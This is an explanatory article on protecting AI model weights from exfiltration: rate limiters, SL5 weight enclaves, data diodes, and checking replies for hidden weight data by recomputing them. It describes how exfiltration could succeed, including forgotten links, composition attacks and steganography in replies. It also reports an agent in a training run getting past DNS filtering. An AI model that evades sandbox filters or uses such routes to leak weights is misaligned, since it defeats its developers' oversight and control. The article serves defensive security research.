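Let *S* be the size of the weights, *c* the factor by which the attacker can compress them, *B* the limit on each exit and *n* the number of exits. The time needed to remove the weights is:

> *T* = *S* / (*cBn*)

Copying an uncompressed one-terabyte model out through a single exit takes 10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days, at a limit of 1 megabyte per second. At a limit of 10 kilobytes per second, it takes about 3.2 years.

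| Situation | Limit of 1 MB/s | Limit of 10 kB/s |
|---|---|---|
| One exit, no compression | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| One exit, fourfold compression | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| Two exits with the same limit, fourfold compression | 1.4 days | 4.8 months |
| One limited exit and a forgotten link of 1 gigabit per second, fourfold compression | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |

When exits have different speeds, the sum of the speeds replaces *Bn*, so one forgotten link can make every other limit irrelevant. That link could be the network administrators use to restart servers, or a line to a backup site. Copies outside the data centre are worse because they never pass through a limited exit. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this should become rarer.

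Slowing a leak helps only if the defender uses the extra time or the model loses its value before the leak finishes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a leak lasting days or weeks gives security staff a chance to intervene, while one lasting months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth having.

The limit also restricts legitimate work. At about four bytes per token, 10 kilobytes per second allows 2,500 tokens per second, shared by everyone who uses the model. That might be enough for a research group, but a public service needs far more. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a provider that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, enough to carry out a terabyte of weights in one day.

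### A limiter that engineers could prove

A simple limiter keeps a counter of how many bytes it may send. The counter rises by *B* every second until it reaches a maximum, *b*, and falls by one for each byte sent. When the counter is too low, data has to wait. The property to prove is:

> In any period of *t* seconds, the device sends at most *b* + *Bt* bytes.

The proof is short. The number of bytes sent equals the counter's starting value, plus the amount added, minus its final value. The counter starts at no more than *b*, gains at most *Bt* and never falls below zero, so at most *b* + *Bt* bytes can be sent.

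An attacker cannot defeat the limiter by disguising the data, because the limiter doesn't need to recognise weights, decode a file format or judge whether a message looks suspicious. A software filter has to interpret traffic and can misread it. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past DNS filtering, which controls the internet names a machine can look up.

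The proof assumes that all outgoing data passes through the device and that nobody inside the network can change *B* or the clock. An attacker might also signal through the timing of messages. The device can prevent this by sending packets of a fixed size on a fixed schedule and filling the empty ones with random data.

### Weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard uses a limit of this kind as its last barrier. Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no outside connection, which contains one or more weight enclaves. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings take place in an enclave because they need the weights. Everything else, including less sensitive models, stays outside the enclaves.

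An enclave runs only software on an approved list. Engineers must test and sign all code before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. This keeps the amount of code small, but the draft doesn't require a proof of that code.

Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and say that a developer needs other controls where this is false. To save bandwidth, they suggest that software in the enclave could combine results before sending them out, or remove the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A powerful model could also send out only the plan of an experiment, and less capable models outside could write and run the code.

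The draft gives no figure for the limit. Each organisation is supposed to choose one that suits its models and likely attackers. The right thresholds remain an open question. The formula is a reason to be pessimistic about *c*, since a better compression method could shorten the removal time after the developer has built the facility.

### Approved operations that leak in combination

Signing controls which operations run on an accelerator, but a compromised host may still choose their order. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of accelerator memory into a work area, and another returns the contents of the work area. Each may satisfy its own specification, but if the host runs the first on a block that holds weights and then runs the second, it receives part of the weights.

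Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. Checking each operation separately cannot rule out such an attack, and checking every sequence by brute force is infeasible because 200 approved operations can form 320 billion sequences of five.

Researchers consider two defences promising. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, engineers could combine many small operations into a few large ones (fused kernels) and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. The host would then have fewer operations to rearrange into a leak. Developers could build fused kernels without the chip maker's help, but this may be more complicated than the firmware approach. It is still unknown whether either method can handle real training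 and research.

The limit at the enclave's boundary still applies if both defences fail. The host may collect the entire model, but it can send it out no faster than the permitted speed.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND proposed a secure inference data centre that would run finished models at SL5. It is designed from the start to restrict how data can leave. The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions, connects them with one-way links called data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for communication between partitions.

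A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Data cannot flow backwards whatever the software does, because the receiving end has no hardware for sending it. A diode that carries prompts in therefore cannot carry weights out. Answers need a separate outward link, and the data sent over that link must still be limited or checked.

One-way links also require different software. Most internet connections rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, which is impossible over a diode, so the sender has to repeat data or add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair errors. A protocol made only for this purpose can be much smaller than general networking software, which makes a proof more realistic.

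RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It would be a poor choice for a chatbot that searches the web or a company that changes its serving code every week, and it would not help with training. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND says developers could build such a centre today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The new claim covers a much narrower task than running an AI company. It is also about a design, since RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next steps.

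### Checking answers by recomputing them

A public service cannot limit its replies to 10 kilobytes per second, so an attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting this by recomputing a sample of the replies on a separate machine.

The method relies on how language models choose words. For each position, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and software then picks one at random. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so the same model, prompt and seed should give almost the same reply each time. A server that hides data in its replies has to choose some tokens differently.

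Rinberg and colleagues define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker prepares one program inside the server and another outside, which may agree on a plan.
2. A referee picks a random string of *n* bits to stand for the weights, and a random seed.
3. The inside program sees both and writes a reply.
4. A checker examines the reply and the seed. If it flags the reply, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise the outside program reads the reply and tries to reconstruct the string. The attacker wins if every bit is right.

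A checker is (*α*, *ε*)-secure if it flags honest replies with probability at most *α* and no attacker wins with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + *ε*, where 2⁻ⁿ is the probability of winning by blind guessing.

The number of replies that the checker would accept limits how much an undetected reply can carry. If it would accept *Aᵢ* different tokens at position *i*, the hidden message has at most this many bits:

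> log₂ *A*₁ + log₂ *A*₂ + … + log₂ *Aₗ*

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a free choice of token carries about 17 bits. A choice between two accepted tokens carries one bit, and a position with only one accepted token carries no information.

#### The test

The checker cannot simply require identical replies, because accelerators round numbers and may add them in a different order when the server is busier. This slightly changes the probabilities and occasionally the chosen token. In the experiments, this noise meant that more than one token could have been chosen at about 2% of positions. To get exact agreement, a developer would have to remove such variation from every library and accelerator routine, and any update could bring it back.

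The checker instead reproduces the random choices from the seed and estimates how likely an honest server with a little rounding noise would be to pick each token. It accepts tokens that score above a threshold. The score alone was unreliable because about 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model received the lowest possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also checked whether a low-scoring token was among the model's most probable choices. If the cutoff is the top eight, a token that passes this second check can carry at most three bits.

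Checking replies takes less compute than generating them. The checker already has the whole reply, so it can process all positions in one pass, which typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. It also needs to check only a sample of replies. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

#### The results

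Rinberg and colleagues generated replies to 500 prompts from real conversations, using four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check reduced the information an attacker could remove undetected to less than 0.5%, a slowdown of at least 200 times. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the attacker could also compress the weights fourfold, the theft would take about 50 days.

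The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result, below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token reply would contain up to five false alarms on average at 1%, but only about one reply in 20 would contain any at 0.01%.

The prompts came from ordinary users. Rinberg and colleagues say that a determined attacker might find prompts that leave more choices open, so the slowdown could be smaller. They also did not test frontier-size models or speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model speeds up replies by drafting tokens for a larger one. Some versions of speculative decoding would widen the range of tokens that the checker has to accept.

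#### What the check still has to trust

The check moves trust to the components that handle logging, sampling and seed generation. The log must record every reply exactly as it left the building, and the attacker must not be able to influence the seeds or predict which replies the checker will sample. These three tasks are small and have clear specifications, so they are reasonable candidates for proof.

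The checking machine is harder to verify because it has to run the model, and so needs the weights and a lot of software. But its code can be simpler and slower than the public service's, and its output channel can be extremely narrow because it reports only whether a reply passed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the computation on several machines with different trusted computing bases, so that one flaw would not compromise them all.

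A cryptographic proof of each reply would avoid the second run, but sending the proof uses outgoing bandwidth. FlashProve's proofs are 19 megabytes per request, which would take over half an hour to send at 10 kilobytes per second.

Recomputation detects hidden data but does not block it. If 10,000 compromised servers each sent a different ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft could be over before anyone read the alert. The provider can hold replies until they pass the check, which adds some delay, or slow down users whose replies look suspicious. A physical limit on outgoing traffic, set just above the normal level, would also stop a sudden burst.

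### A module that holds the weights

With the secure weight module, the boundary would be tighter, enclosing the hardware that stores the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe the module as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse.

A hardware module could accept encrypted weights and prompts and return answers, with no command for reading the weights back. Such fixed-function hardware may be easier to prove secure than a general-purpose processor because nobody can load new code into it. The proof would only have to cover a fixed set of commands and internal states, not every program an attacker might manage to run. It could also apply directly to the circuit design, so engineers would not have to trust an operating system or software compiler.

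Noninterference, the usual definition of secrecy, cannot hold for the weights, because a model's answers are supposed to depend on them. Engineers could instead prove that data leaves only as answers, through one port and below a fixed rate.

One drawback is that a fixed circuit is hard to change. A flaw may require a new chip, and a new kind of model may need operations that the old chip lacks. A terabyte of weights also needs the memory of several accelerators, so the "module" might be a whole server with encrypted links between its chips. A proof of the design would not reveal a change made in the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection.

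### What the limits cost researchers

Researchers often change a few lines of code, run them and look at the result. In a weight enclave, each change would first have to pass testing and signing. Thiergart and colleagues try to keep this work fast by allowing unreviewed experiments, including those written by AI, in confined machines outside the enclaves. This helps when an experiment can use a less sensitive model, but much less when researchers have to look inside the protected one.

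Many developers will reach a lower level first. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. A developer should be able to introduce these controls in six to 12 months. The group behind the SL5 standard is working towards 2028 or 2029, partly because secure buildings and new accelerator features take years to prepare.

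Limiting what can leave may hinder training across several sites the most. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. Machines that train a model together regularly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange transfers 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, that would take 23 days, while ordinary training may need an exchange every few seconds.

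Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a form of reinforcement learning could work with sites exchanging gradients this way once a day. They accept that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules and have asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to replace physical media.

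The limiter also cannot monitor data that leaves on the drives. Someone has to carry them out of the building, and a case that holds 2 terabytes of gradients could hold the entire model instead. The draft requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The security of these transfers depends on those two people and on the code that encrypts the drives.
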